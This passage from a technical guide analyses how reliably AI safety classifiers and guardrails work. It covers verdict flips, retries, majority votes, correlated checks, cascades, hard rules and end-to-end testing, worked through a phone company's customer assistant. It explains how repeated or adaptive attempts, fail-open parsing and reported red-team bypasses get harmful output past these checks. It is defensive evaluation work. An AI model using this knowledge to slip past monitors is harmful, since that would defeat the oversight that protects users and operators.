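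The classifiers did respond to the policy. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict version with a lenient one, between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe, as they should. But equivalent rewrites also flipped verdicts on cases with an obvious answer. Depending on the model, these flips made up 18% to 43% of all the flips observed.

Adding version tags and review notes to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, even though this text isn't part of the rules. The results also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess of the four smaller models under the first policy and the largest under a second one. The phone company therefore can't rely on someone else's measurements of a classifier's stability, and it should retest the classifier after every edit to its policy, even a changed date.

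For Gemini Flash, 153 comparisons failed because the model returned a malformed reply to the reworded policy. Weng and colleagues get an overall excess of 26.6% if they count each of these as a flip, and 7.6% if they leave them out. An application that fails closed would have blocked those items, so the higher figure may be closer to what its customers would notice.

Changing the wording of the judged text is a separate test from changing the policy. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated English answers into five other languages and had six models judge every version on six criteria, including safety and helpfulness. Most answers concerned automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and a smaller set concerned violence and other obvious harms.

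Their results show that the percentage of matching verdicts can mislead. On the advice answers, the judge Command-A returned the same safety verdict across languages 98.67% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.09. This can happen when nearly all the verdicts are the same. A classifier that marks 1% of answers as unsafe at random in each language will match itself on 98% of them without detecting anything. On the set about violence, where verdicts varied more, most of the judges had an alpha of 0.75 or more for safety.

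The phone company has the same imbalance, since only 2% of its drafts are unacceptable. If 1% of all verdicts change on repetition, that is 1,000 a day, which in the worst case could affect half of the 2,000 unacceptable drafts. The company should measure how often verdicts change separately for acceptable and unacceptable drafts.

### When two classifiers disagree

When two different models reach different verdicts on the same text under the same policy, neither has changed its own verdict. Weng and colleagues found that pairs of classifiers disagreed on 12% to 37% of records. This is well above any of the rates at which a model changed its verdict when the same call was repeated, so random variation explains only a small part of the disagreement.

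Much of the disagreement between judges is systematic. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice answers collected by Vishnubhotla and colleagues unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges labelled far fewer of them unsafe. Larsen compared Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku as judges on about 35,000 responses, and they agreed on 89.1% of labels. Llama labelled 940 responses as refusals that Claude labelled as compliance, while the reverse happened for only 6.

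A company can't settle such a dispute by calling either model again, because each will mostly repeat its own reading of the policy. Someone has to decide which reading is intended and write it down. Replacing the classifier or accepting a provider's upgrade can suddenly change verdicts on this scale, so the company should run the old and new versions on the same saved texts before switching.

### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

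A deterministic classifier repeats its mistakes as reliably as its correct verdicts. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with multiple-choice questions in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*. They asked each question ten times and called the result consistent if at least nine answers were the same. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B was consistently right on 80% of the questions and consistently wrong on 18%, so it repeated nearly all of its wrong answers.

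The same thing happens with safety verdicts. In one record that Weng and colleagues describe, an agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The classifier labeled the refusal unsafe every time they repeated the prompt. The label changed to safe only when they moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy.

Alotaibi and Ahmed had a grader judge every response five times, and an annotator who couldn't see the results labelled some of the same responses. The annotator agreed with the grader's majority verdict on 56% of the 341 responses where the five judgements were split, which is no better than chance, and on 79% of a sample of 80 where they were unanimous. Split judgements are therefore a good sign that a response is hard to judge, but unanimous judgements are weaker evidence that the verdict is right. Some of the annotator's disagreement with unanimous verdicts comes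 from the annotator's own inconsistency, since 7% of the annotator's labels changed on a second reading.

Repeatability is still useful because an engineer who gets the same verdict every time can reproduce a complaint, find the cause and confirm that a repair worked. Pinhanez and colleagues also point out that in many countries, a company that gives customers different answers to identical questions may face claims of deception or discrimination.

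### Running the test

To measure its own classifier, the phone company could proceed like this:

1. Save 500 drafts together with everything the classifier reads, including the customer's question and any added context. Include ordinary drafts, drafts that staff have marked as unacceptable, and drafts that scored near the threshold. The generator must not run again during the test, because new drafts would mix its variation with the classifier's.
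2. Use the classifier exactly as it runs in production, with the same host, model version, temperature, policy text and code for reading the reply.
3. Judge each draft 20 times, which takes 10,000 calls. Spread them over several days and over quiet and busy hours, mixed in with normal traffic.
4. Store the score, the verdict, the time and the model version for every call. Keep "no usable result" as a separate outcome.
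5. For each draft, calculate the share of calls that passed. List the drafts that received both verdicts, and have staff label them without seeing the verdicts, along with a sample of drafts that always passed.
6. Repeat the test with a reworded policy, then with another model, changing one thing at a time. Compare each result with the flip rate from the original test.

Sending all 20 copies of a draft at once could hide variation in the verdicts, because the copies might share one batch and so one order of addition. A cache that returns the first verdict 19 more times would make any classifier look perfectly repeatable. Pinhanez and colleagues ran most of their models themselves, partly because commercial services may have undisclosed caches.

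A brief check gives little assurance. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* reports that one simple task gave identical output twice before the experiments, which then used a single run per setting. The pairs that later differed came from those experiments. Testing on a different server can be just as misleading. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports that the team's own server reproduced all 34 repeated calls exactly, while a hosted model behind a proxy reproduced none of four, despite receiving requests with the same seed. Four comparisons are very few, and the proxy or the host may have discarded the seed without notice, but a customer of such a service would be in the same position.

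The company needs only a few repetitions to estimate the average flip rate. When Weng and colleagues went from three calls per item to six, their estimates of same-call flips changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Estimating how often the classifier blocks a particular draft takes many more. If a draft passes 20 times out of 20, the classifier could still block it in up to about 14% of calls, at 95% confidence. After 100 passes out of 100, that limit falls to 3%. It makes sense to start with 20 calls for every draft and add more for those that could do serious harm.

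The stored scores help explain the flips. If a draft's scores range from 0.47 to 0.52 and the threshold is 0.5, the classifier is fairly steady and the draft is borderline. The company can lower the threshold a little, send drafts that score in that range to a person, or clarify the rule. If the scores jump between 0.1 and 0.9, moving the threshold won't help much. The classifier is probably interpreting the policy in two ways, and its written explanations may show which sentence is ambiguous.

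### The same average from different items

The estimate of 200 leaks a day came from multiplying 2,000 unacceptable drafts by an average miss rate of 10%. The classifier could have that average because it passes each unacceptable draft at random one time in ten, or because it always passes the same 10% of drafts and always blocks the rest. A benchmark that runs the classifier only once on each item can't distinguish the two.

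A second call on the same drafts can distinguish random misses from fixed ones. With random misses, the chance that two calls disagree on a draft is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, so 360 drafts get different verdicts and only 20 pass both times. With fixed misses, no verdict changes and the same 200 drafts pass again. The last column of the table shows a mixture, in which the classifier always blocks 1,700 drafts, always passes 100, and passes the other 200 half the time.

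| Unacceptable drafts, out of 2,000 | Each passes one time in ten | One in ten always passes | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on a single call | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Get different verdicts on two calls | 360 | 0 | 100 |
| Pass on both calls | 20 | 200 | 150 |

With m for the miss rate on a single call and f for the share of unacceptable drafts whose verdict differs between two calls, the last row follows from the first two:

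share that passes both times = m − f/2

In the mixture, this is 10% − 2.5% = 7.5%, or 150 drafts. The mixture's flip rate of 5% is close to several rates measured on general models. If the phone company's classifier is similar, most of its leaks on any one day would get through again on a second call. This comparison is rough because the studies measured flips on all kinds of items, while the formula requires the rate on unacceptable drafts alone.

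Real models with the same average accuracy do differ in this way. In the tests by Pinhanez and colleagues at temperature 1, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite model both answered about 46% of questions correctly, and their overall accuracy hardly changed over ten repetitions. But DeepSeek's model was consistent on 34% of the questions and the Granite model on only 11%.

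Random misses are often easy to fix. If every unacceptable draft scores 0.9 for "unsafe" and some get through only because the application samples the verdict at temperature 1, the application can instead block every draft that scores above 0.5. This blocks all 2,000 drafts without adding calls. Where no score is available, lowering the temperature or taking a majority vote over several calls helps.

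Neither change would catch the drafts that always pass. If the classifier scores a false promise of a discount at 0.05, the promise will pass at any temperature and in every vote, and a threshold low enough to catch it would block many good answers. The company has to find out what the classifier is missing. The classifier may need the customer's contract, a clearer rule about discounts, or labelled examples of such promises. Or the company may have to use a different classifier or an ordinary program that compares every amount in the draft with the price list.

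A deterministic mode has a more limited effect on the mixture. It gives each of the 200 borderline drafts a fixed verdict, and if half of them pass, the company still has 200 leaks a day. But the same drafts now leak every time, so the company can find them in a test and check whether a policy change has stopped the leaks.

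## Calculating the effect of retries, votes and additional checks

When the classifier blocks a draft, many applications request another from the generator. Because the generator samples its output, the second draft may be acceptable, but it may also be unacceptable and get past the classifier. The estimate of 200 leaks a day was based on one draft per request, so it doesn't apply when the application retries.

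### When the application regenerates after a block

Suppose a customer asks the phone company's assistant to confirm a discount that doesn't exist. The generator tends to agree with customers, and 80% of its drafts for this request confirm the discount. The classifier misses 10% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the acceptable drafts. A single attempt can end in three ways:

- The customer gets an unacceptable answer: 0.80 × 0.10 = 8%.
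- The customer gets an acceptable answer: 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%.
- The classifier blocks the draft: the remaining 73%.

Each further attempt has the same 8% chance of a leak, but the application makes it only if the classifier has blocked all the earlier drafts. With three attempts, the leak rate is 8% + 0.73 × 8% + 0.73² × 8% = 18.1%. With a for the chance that one attempt leaks and B for the chance that it ends in a block, the formula for n attempts is:

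leak rate = a × (1 − Bⁿ) / (1 − B)

As n grows, Bⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the leak rate approaches 0.08 / 0.27, or about 30%.

| Attempts allowed | Leak | Acceptable answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 19% | 73% |
| 3 | 18% | 43% | 39% |
| Unlimited | 30% | 70% | 0% |

In every row, about 30% of the answers that reach the customer are unacceptable. Retrying turns some refusals into answers, so it also increases the number of unacceptable answers delivered. A company that tracks only how many customers get an answer would see a large improvement and miss that increase.

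Some applications tell the generator what was wrong instead of just asking again. In *LLM with Guardrails*, an example from Conductor, an open-source system for running multi-step processes, the classifier writes a specific repair instruction. The generator rewrites the draft, the classifier judges it again, and a second failure ends the process with an error. The example allows only one repair because an endless loop eventually produces text that merely gets past the classifier.

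Repair can increase both acceptable answers and leaks. Suppose it halves the share of unacceptable drafts to 40%, but the remaining violations are subtler and the classifier misses 30% of them. The second attempt then leaks 12% of the time, so the total leak rate after two attempts is 8% + 0.73 × 12% = 16.8%, compared with 13.8% for two ordinary attempts. Repair also raises the share of customers who get an acceptable answer from 33% to 61%.

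The application also has to deliver the right version. Conductor's example returns the original draft in the "answer" field and the rewritten one in "repairedAnswer". An application that reads "answer" after a repair would show the customer the text the classifier rejected.

### How many retries are worth making

Most blocked drafts may be false alarms, and a retry can get an acceptable answer through for those requests. Suppose the phone company's 2,000 unacceptable drafts all come from 2,500 difficult requests like the one above, and the generator always answers the other 97,500 requests acceptably. The false alarm rate is 5% throughout.

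| Attempt | Requests that reach it | Leaks | Acceptable answers | Acceptable answers per leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 200 | 93,100 | 466 |
| 2 | 6,700 | 146 | 4,978 | 34 |
| 3 | 1,576 | 107 | 485 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 985 | 78 | 196 | 2.5 |

The second attempt recovers almost 5,000 acceptable answers. By the third, most of the easy requests have succeeded, and difficult ones make up 85% of those remaining. Allowing three attempts produces 453 leaks a day, more than twice the original 200. On these figures, one retry is defensible for ordinary answers, but a second is hard to justify.

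The case for even one retry depends on false alarms being random. If the classifier blocks every draft about a certain topic, a retry recovers none of those answers. The second attempt then adds 146 leaks and only 347 acceptable answers, or 2.4 acceptable answers per leak. The company can check whether false alarms are random by having staff review a sample of second drafts.

### When the same text comes back

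A retry can also send the classifier text it has already judged. Suppose the application emails bill explanations, and a scheduled job resubmits each blocked email every ten minutes until it passes. The text never changes, but the verdict might. If the classifier passes this text one time in ten, the chance that it passes at least once in ten tries is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

The total number of leaks depends on how the classifier's misses are distributed. If it misses each of the 2,000 unacceptable drafts at random 10% of the time, it passes about 1,303 of them at least once in ten tries. If it always passes the same 200 and blocks the rest, the total stays at 200. In the earlier mixture, where 100 drafts always pass and 200 pass half the time, the total is about 300.

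A user can also deliberately repeat attempts until one succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) scores robustness to adaptive attackers accordingly, counting the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. The test excludes the model's production classifiers, but the same scoring suits a complete application. A system that is safe in 99.9% of independent attempts has only a 37% chance of being safe in all of 1,000 attempts, and an attacker who learns from each refusal would probably succeed more often than one making independent attempts.

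### Limiting repeated attempts

The simplest remedy is to cap attempts, and the cap has to cover every part of the software that can retry. If the application allows two attempts and the program that calls it also allows two, a single request can produce four drafts. Retries of a classifier call that returned no verdict need a separate limit.

The application can also store the verdict for each text and reuse it when the same text returns. Alotaibi and Ahmed stored each of their grader's verdicts under the exact text and the grader's identity, so that identical responses always got the same label. In the email example, storing the first verdict keeps the chance of a pass at 10% instead of 65%. The phone company should also store each verdict under the policy version and any context the classifier read, because a change in the contract may make a previously wrong draft right.

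A stored verdict also preserves mistakes, so staff need a way to overturn it. It matches only identical text, so adding a single comma creates a new entry. To limit reworded attempts, the application can count blocks per session or per account. If the classifier blocks 90% of unacceptable items and the third block ends the session, an average of 0.33 unacceptable items get through before the session ends. An innocent customer who asks ten questions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 1% chance of reaching three blocks. Her chance is much higher if all ten questions concern a topic that the classifier often flags by mistake.

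If the application regenerates after a block, it should count blocked requests instead of blocked drafts. Otherwise a single difficult question could use up the customer's whole allowance.

OpenAI assesses risk across whole accounts, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). An account that reaches a risk threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity may get deeper automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, or suspend it. Companies that serve many people through OpenAI's interface can attach an identifier for each end user, so that one person's behaviour is less likely to affect the company's other customers. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool because legitimate security researchers can also trigger it.

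When the attempts run out, the application should return a reply that staff wrote in advance, such as "I can't confirm discounts here. You can see your current offers in your account." An apology written by the generator would also need checking, and it might repeat the promise it is apologising for.

### Taking a vote on the same text

Asking the classifier three times and following the majority can correct random errors. Suppose each call independently misses a particular draft 10% of the time. The majority misses it if exactly two calls pass it or all three do:

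3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

For a draft that each call misses 60% of the time, the same formula gives a miss rate of 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 65%, slightly worse than a single call. The break-even point is a 50% miss rate per call. Voting makes the classifier's more frequent answer more likely to be the final result, whether or not that answer is right.

Three calls can also follow other rules:

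| Rule | Misses a draft with a 10% miss rate | Misses a draft with a 60% miss rate | False alarms, 5% per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 10% | 60% | 5% |
| Block if at least two calls block | 2.8% | 65% | 0.7% |
| Block if any call blocks | 0.1% | 22% | 14% |
| Block only if all three block | 27% | 94% | 0.01% |

Blocking on a single flag catches each draft most of the time, but it nearly triples false alarms. That may be acceptable for refunds, where a false alarm only sends the case to staff.

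A majority vote reduces the 200 daily leaks among the 2,000 unacceptable drafts to 56 if the misses are random. The number stays at about 200 if the same drafts always pass. It also stays at about 200 in the mixture, because a draft that passes half of all single calls also passes half of all votes. The repeated-call test described earlier shows which drafts a vote could help with.

Alotaibi and Ahmed labelled each response by a majority vote of five judgements, but the labels still varied. When they graded one full run twice, taking a majority vote each time, 1% to 8% of the labels changed, depending on the safeguard. Voting also didn't remove the graders' leniency. In a sample of 618 responses, chosen mainly because they were hard to judge, the human annotator called 494 harmful and the automated graders called 402 harmful.

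### Two checks that can each block

A different classifier might not repeat a mistake that one classifier makes on all three calls. When either of two checks can block a draft, the draft leaks only if both miss it. If each misses 10% and their errors are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1%, or 20 leaks a day instead of 200.

Errors are rarely independent, because a subtle promise that fools one classifier is more likely than average to fool another. The joint miss rate follows from the definition of correlation. Give each check the value 1 when it misses a draft and 0 when it catches it. The covariance of these two values is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives:

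joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With both miss rates at 10%, the square root is 0.09. A correlation of 0.5 then gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, or 110 leaks a day. The second check misses 10% of all unacceptable drafts but 55% of those the first check missed. Adding it nearly halves the leaks, which may be worth the cost, but a company that assumed independence would have expected a tenfold reduction.

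Differences in difficulty between drafts are enough to make two checks' misses strongly correlated. Suppose nine in ten unacceptable drafts are blatant and each check misses 2% of them, while one in ten is subtle and each check misses 82% of those. Each check then misses 10% overall. Even if the checks err independently on each draft, both miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8% of drafts, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.64. Using a second classifier from another vendor would not lower this correlation unless it catches more of the subtle drafts.

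A second check also adds false alarms, since either check can block an acceptable draft. If each check wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable drafts, the two together block 9.75% if their false alarms are independent and about 7.4% if the correlation is 0.5. Similar checks share more errors of both kinds, so the second adds less protection but also refuses fewer extra customers.

Anthropic found that a linear probe's errors overlapped less with those of other checks. The probe is a very small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations while it writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two separate guard models as safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to look for weaknesses, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger guard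 model's scores than the smaller guard model's did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger guard model worked much better than using either alone, while averaging those of the two guard models gave modest gains.

This happened even though the probe and the guard models learned from the same kind of data, which suggests that activations supply different information from text. The comparison somewhat favours all the combinations because Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights on the same test data, but equal weights were nearly as good for the probe. A company that rents its generator from another provider usually can't read its activations, so it would have to find another way to get variety among its checks.

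### Cascades, where both stages must agree

Adding a second classifier doesn't always reduce leaks. In a cascade, a first stage that uses little compute checks everything and sends suspicious items to a second stage that uses more, and only the second stage can block. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a low-compute step quickly rejected most of the image and left the ambiguous parts for later steps.

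The cascade blocks a draft only if both stages recognise a violation, so their detection rates multiply. If the first stage catches 95% of unacceptable drafts and the second catches 85% of those it receives, the cascade catches 95% × 85%, or about 81%. If either classifier could block a draft on its own, and their errors were independent, together they would catch 1 − 0.05 × 0.15 = 99.25%. Of the phone company's 2,000 unacceptable drafts, the cascade would let through 385, compared with 15 if either classifier could block.

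Cascades save money and reduce false alarms. If the first stage flags 10% of the 98,000 acceptable drafts and the second blocks 5% of those, customers lose 490 good answers. They would lose 9,800 if the first stage blocked every draft it flagged. The operator can therefore set the first stage to flag more drafts. Even an improved second stage can't catch a bad draft that the first stage passes, so the cascade's miss rate can't be lower than the first stage's.

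OpenAI describes a cascade of this kind for GPT-5.6. Fast classifiers check whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If any of them flags it, a reasoning model classifies the answer by threat category and blocks it if it is high-risk. OpenAI tested the whole cascade on deliberately difficult cases from real traffic, its own investigations and synthetic examples. The table shows the cascade's recall on these cases.

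| | Prompts | Generated answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The cascade missed about 5% of the biology cases and 19% of the cybersecurity cases. Average traffic contains easier cases, so these aren't estimates of its miss rate in everyday use.

The three columns also allow a rough test of whether the prompt check and the answer check make independent errors. OpenAI doesn't explain how it computes the overall figure, so the test assumes that a case counts as caught if the system flagged either the prompt or the answer, and that all three figures cover the same cases. If the errors were independent, the system would then miss 1.3% of the biology cases and 5.1% of the cybersecurity cases. It actually missed 5.2% and 19.4%, which would imply correlations of about 0.4 and 0.8 between the two checks' errors. In cybersecurity,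 checking the prompt as well as the answer would have raised the share of cases caught by less than one percentage point.

Recall on a fixed set is also a poor measure of how well the checks stop people who adapt. In every round of testing up to the launch, the UK AI Security Institute found bypass methods that worked across many prohibited cybersecurity requests, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels, which real attackers can't. OpenAI addressed the specific methods, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

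Anthropic's results show how much a cascade can save. Its paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight prohibited questions, and Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious weakness when one method succeeded on more than five. They compared four systems:

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses / test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
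| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the two-stage cascade, the first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second and sends on about 10% of traffic. If a second-stage call uses 1 unit of compute, the average exchange uses 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Further savings therefore had to come from a first stage that used less compute. The probe provided them because it reuses numbers the generator has already computed.

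The last system sent 5.5% of a month's real traffic to its second stage and flagged 0.05% of that traffic for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. For escalated exchanges, the system adds 55% of the probe's logit to 45% of the classifier's, so a high probe score can outweigh a classifier score that leans slightly towards harmless. This catches some violations that a strict two-stage rule would miss.

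The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better protection. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 1.7 serious weaknesses, so finding one is not a clear improvement. The systems also protected different generators, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some of the tests. The number of weaknesses fell from 13 to 2 when a classifier read the request and answer together, which is more informative, though those totals are small too. This result counts against Conductor's advice to show the output check only the draft. Conductor gives that advice because the request could contain instructions aimed at the judge.

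### What happened when seven safeguards ran together

Developers often recommend stacking safeguards on the assumption that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested that assumption on seven safeguards, any of which could stop a harmful answer: two tests for unusual wording, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, two probes, an added instruction encouraging refusal, and a method that runs several altered copies of a request and follows the majority. The generators were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b, small models from 2023. The main results come from Vicuna, which they chose because it is weakly protected and they needed failures to test whether the safeguards fail together.

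They attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful requests, three times over. Between pairs of safeguards other than the guard model, the correlation in which requests succeeded was 0.49 to 0.65. Most of this apparent overlap came from some requests being easier than others, as in the earlier example of blatant and subtle drafts, rather than from shared weaknesses. As their main control, they repeated the attack with no safeguard. Two such runs had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than 0.026. A second control, for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected generator, removed 71% of the average correlation.

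In this test, the guard model reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. The altered copies reduced it to 65%, and the other five safeguards left it between 72% and 75%. The guard model made little difference against a second kind of attack, which succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard and 19% with the guard model. A company that tested only the first kind would have overestimated the guard model's protection.

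Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran the safeguards together and compared the results with estimates from the separate tests. They estimated leaks by counting the requests on which every safeguard had failed when tested alone, and false refusals by counting the harmless requests that at least one safeguard had refused.

| Vicuna, main attack | Estimated from separate tests | Measured together |
|---|---|---|
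| Leaks, six safeguards without the guard model | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Leaks, all seven safeguards | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| False refusals, all seven safeguards | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The estimates understated leaks wherever there were enough leaks to compare. Four pairs of safeguards showed the same underestimate, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to safeguards affecting one another, but chance probably explains part of it. The two wording tests blocked none of the main attack's prompts, so they had no obvious way to interact. Together they let through 72%, the same as one of them alone, but the estimate was 65%. A random attack doesn't succeed on exactly the same requests in every run, so counting only the requests that succeeded in both runs underestimates the share that gets past both tests. The joint miss formula, with the measured rates of 72%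 and 74% and a correlation of 0.60, also gives 65%. To avoid this error, the phone company should run both checks on the same saved drafts and count how many both miss.

The evidence that the safeguards interact is stronger for false refusals, because the harmless requests involved no random attack. The full set refused 23 of 100 harmless requests that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change what the generator reads or writes, so the others no longer judge the same material as in their separate tests. On another 400 harmless requests, the estimated refusal rate was 0.90, and the combined safeguards refused 398. The phone company could see a smaller effect of this kind if it adds "be careful about refunds" to the generator's instructions and then measures its output check on drafts from before the change.

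With Llama 2, all seven safeguards together allowed no successful attack in 300 attempts. They also refused all 500 harmless requests, which made the system unusable. The generator alone had refused half of the first 100.

These results can't be used to estimate correlations or leak rates for a modern customer-service assistant, because the generators are old, the traffic was mostly hostile, and several safeguards differ from those a company would buy today. They are better evidence that a company shouldn't combine separate test results into one figure without also measuring the complete application.

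### What fixed rules add

Ordinary code can enforce some policies without a classifier. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same text, so resubmitting the text or taking a vote doesn't change the result. Suppose 60 of the phone company's 200 daily leaks contain a price that isn't on its price list. A rule that compares each price it detects in a draft with the list removes the unlisted ones, however convincing the sentence around them is.

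Temporal, which makes software for running long processes, has an example called *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*. It applies hard rules after a model has classified a message as safe, review or block. A rule can only change the verdict to "block". In the example, the model classifies a friendly product comment as safe, but a rule blocks it because it contains an email address. The record includes both the model's reasoning and the reason the rule blocked the comment.

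Rules can only add blocks, so they can't cause a leak that the classifier would have prevented, but they can cause false alarms. For example, the phone company's assistant may properly write "We have sent the confirmation to" followed by the customer's own email address, and Temporal's rule would block that message. A better rule would compare the address with the one in the customer's account.

Conductor runs its rules before any model call, which saves money and keeps card numbers away from the model. Its pattern for payment cards looks for 16 digits, and Conductor warns that it will match some order numbers. The pattern also misses American Express cards, which have 15 digits. Adding the standard checksum for card numbers would remove about nine in ten accidental matches, since only one in ten random numbers satisfies it.

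Rules applied to free text miss any wording their author didn't anticipate. A search for "€40" doesn't find "forty euros", and no list of words covers every way to promise a discount. Rules work better on structured data such as the refund tool's amount field, where the application can reject anything over €50 without interpreting language. A limit on single refunds still allows two refunds of €40, so the company also needs a limit per customer and per month. None of these limits checks whether the company charged the customer twice.

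Running the rules after the classifier also lets the company measure how often the classifier misses violations, because each time a rule correctly overrides a "safe" verdict, the classifier has missed one. If a rule blocked 500 real violations last month and the classifier had passed 100 of them, the classifier's miss rate on that kind of violation was 20%. The company gets this figure from live traffic without labelling a separate test set, although it covers only violations that a rule can recognise.

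## Testing the whole application and stating what is guaranteed

Alotaibi and Ahmed combined safeguards and found that testing each part separately doesn't give a reliable figure for the whole. The phone company therefore has to test the complete application, then decide how much it can promise if the result is good.

### A test in six steps

1. Run the production configuration. Send labelled requests through the application with the same models, prompts, thresholds, retries and streaming settings that customers get. Record what reaches the screen and which tools run, with times. The test fails if forbidden text appears or a forbidden action starts, even if the application removes the text a second later.
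2. Delay the classifier. Put a small program between the application and the classifier that holds each verdict back for 1, 5 and then 30 seconds. The test fails if text appears or a refund starts before the verdict arrives.
3. Break the classifier. Have the same program return a service error, an empty reply, half a record, a refusal and a word outside the agreed format. The test fails if the application delivers the item, except on paths where the company has chosen to fail open.
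4. Repeat prompts. Send the requests that could do the most harm several hundred times each. Unlike in the earlier repeatability test, the generator writes a new answer every time. The test fails if a single run leaks.
5. Review passed answers. Staff read a random sample of the answers that customers received. The test fails if the upper bound on the leak rate, explained below, exceeds a limit that the company set before the review.
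6. Start again after any change of model, prompt or threshold. The new version fails if it fails any earlier step, or if it leaks on a saved request that the old version handled correctly.

The tester first has to record the customer's side of the connection, because the server's log may contain only the final apology even if the customer saw three sentences of the withdrawn answer before it.

The labelled requests should include harmless ones that look suspicious. Arize's *Designing Realtime Guardrails*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, gives an example in which a support assistant receives 13 messages. Three are ordinary questions that contain words such as "ignore" or "override", including one from a customer who wants the shop to ignore a duplicate charge. A strict word filter blocks these questions, and a lenient one misses an attack. A third design uses a model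 to judge only the ambiguous messages, and it catches the missed attack without blocking the ordinary questions. The application logs each check's decision and delay next to the message's label, so a developer can compare all three designs on the same traffic.

Delaying the classifier makes a rare timing fault easy to find. In the earlier example, the refund call came before the verdict for 5% of the forbidden requests that the classifier flagged. A test with 20 such requests would miss the fault 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). With a five-second delay, the fault would show up on the first request or soon after.

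Published sample code can fail the third step. Arize's example blocks a message only if the classifier's reply begins with the word "attack", so a reply of "This is an attack" lets the message through. The instruction to the classifier also shows the word between code marks, and if the classifier copied those marks, the attack would get through despite the correct verdict. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) also treats any reply that can't be parsed as "allow". That does little harm in the paper's experiments, because a malformed reply to an attack counts as a miss in the results. In a live application, an update that changes the format of the replies could cause the same rule to let everything through.

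### Reviewing answers that passed

Complaints are a poor substitute for a random sample, because a customer who receives a false promise of a discount has no reason to complain until the next bill. The sample has to be large enough to contain leaks. At a leak rate of 0.2%, a sample of 500 answers has a 37% chance of containing no leaks, and a sample of about 1,500 has a 5% chance.

The company can sample more answers from risky topics if it then weights each topic's leak rate by that topic's share of all answers. Say 10% of answers concern discounts, and staff find 12 leaks in 1,000 of those and 1 leak in 1,000 of the others. The overall rate is 0.1 × 1.2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.21%. Dividing the 13 leaks by the 2,000 answers checked would give 0.65%, about three times too high.

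Reviewers make mistakes too, and when leaks are rare, most of the answers they flag may be fine. A reviewer who wrongly flags 1% of good answers will report about 30 false leaks in a sample of 3,000, compared with about 6 real ones. A second person should check every flagged answer against the customer's contract. The company can find out how many leaks reviewers miss by mixing in some drafts it knows are unacceptable.

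### What a clean test allows the company to claim

Suppose the company draws 3,000 requests at random from its traffic, runs them through the application and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

The clean test is still consistent with a leak rate of 0.1%, which would mean 100 leaks a day at 100,000 requests a day. Dividing 3 by the number of requests tested gives roughly the highest leak rate consistent with a test that found no leaks. To claim at most 10 leaks a day, the company would need to test about 30,000 requests without a leak.

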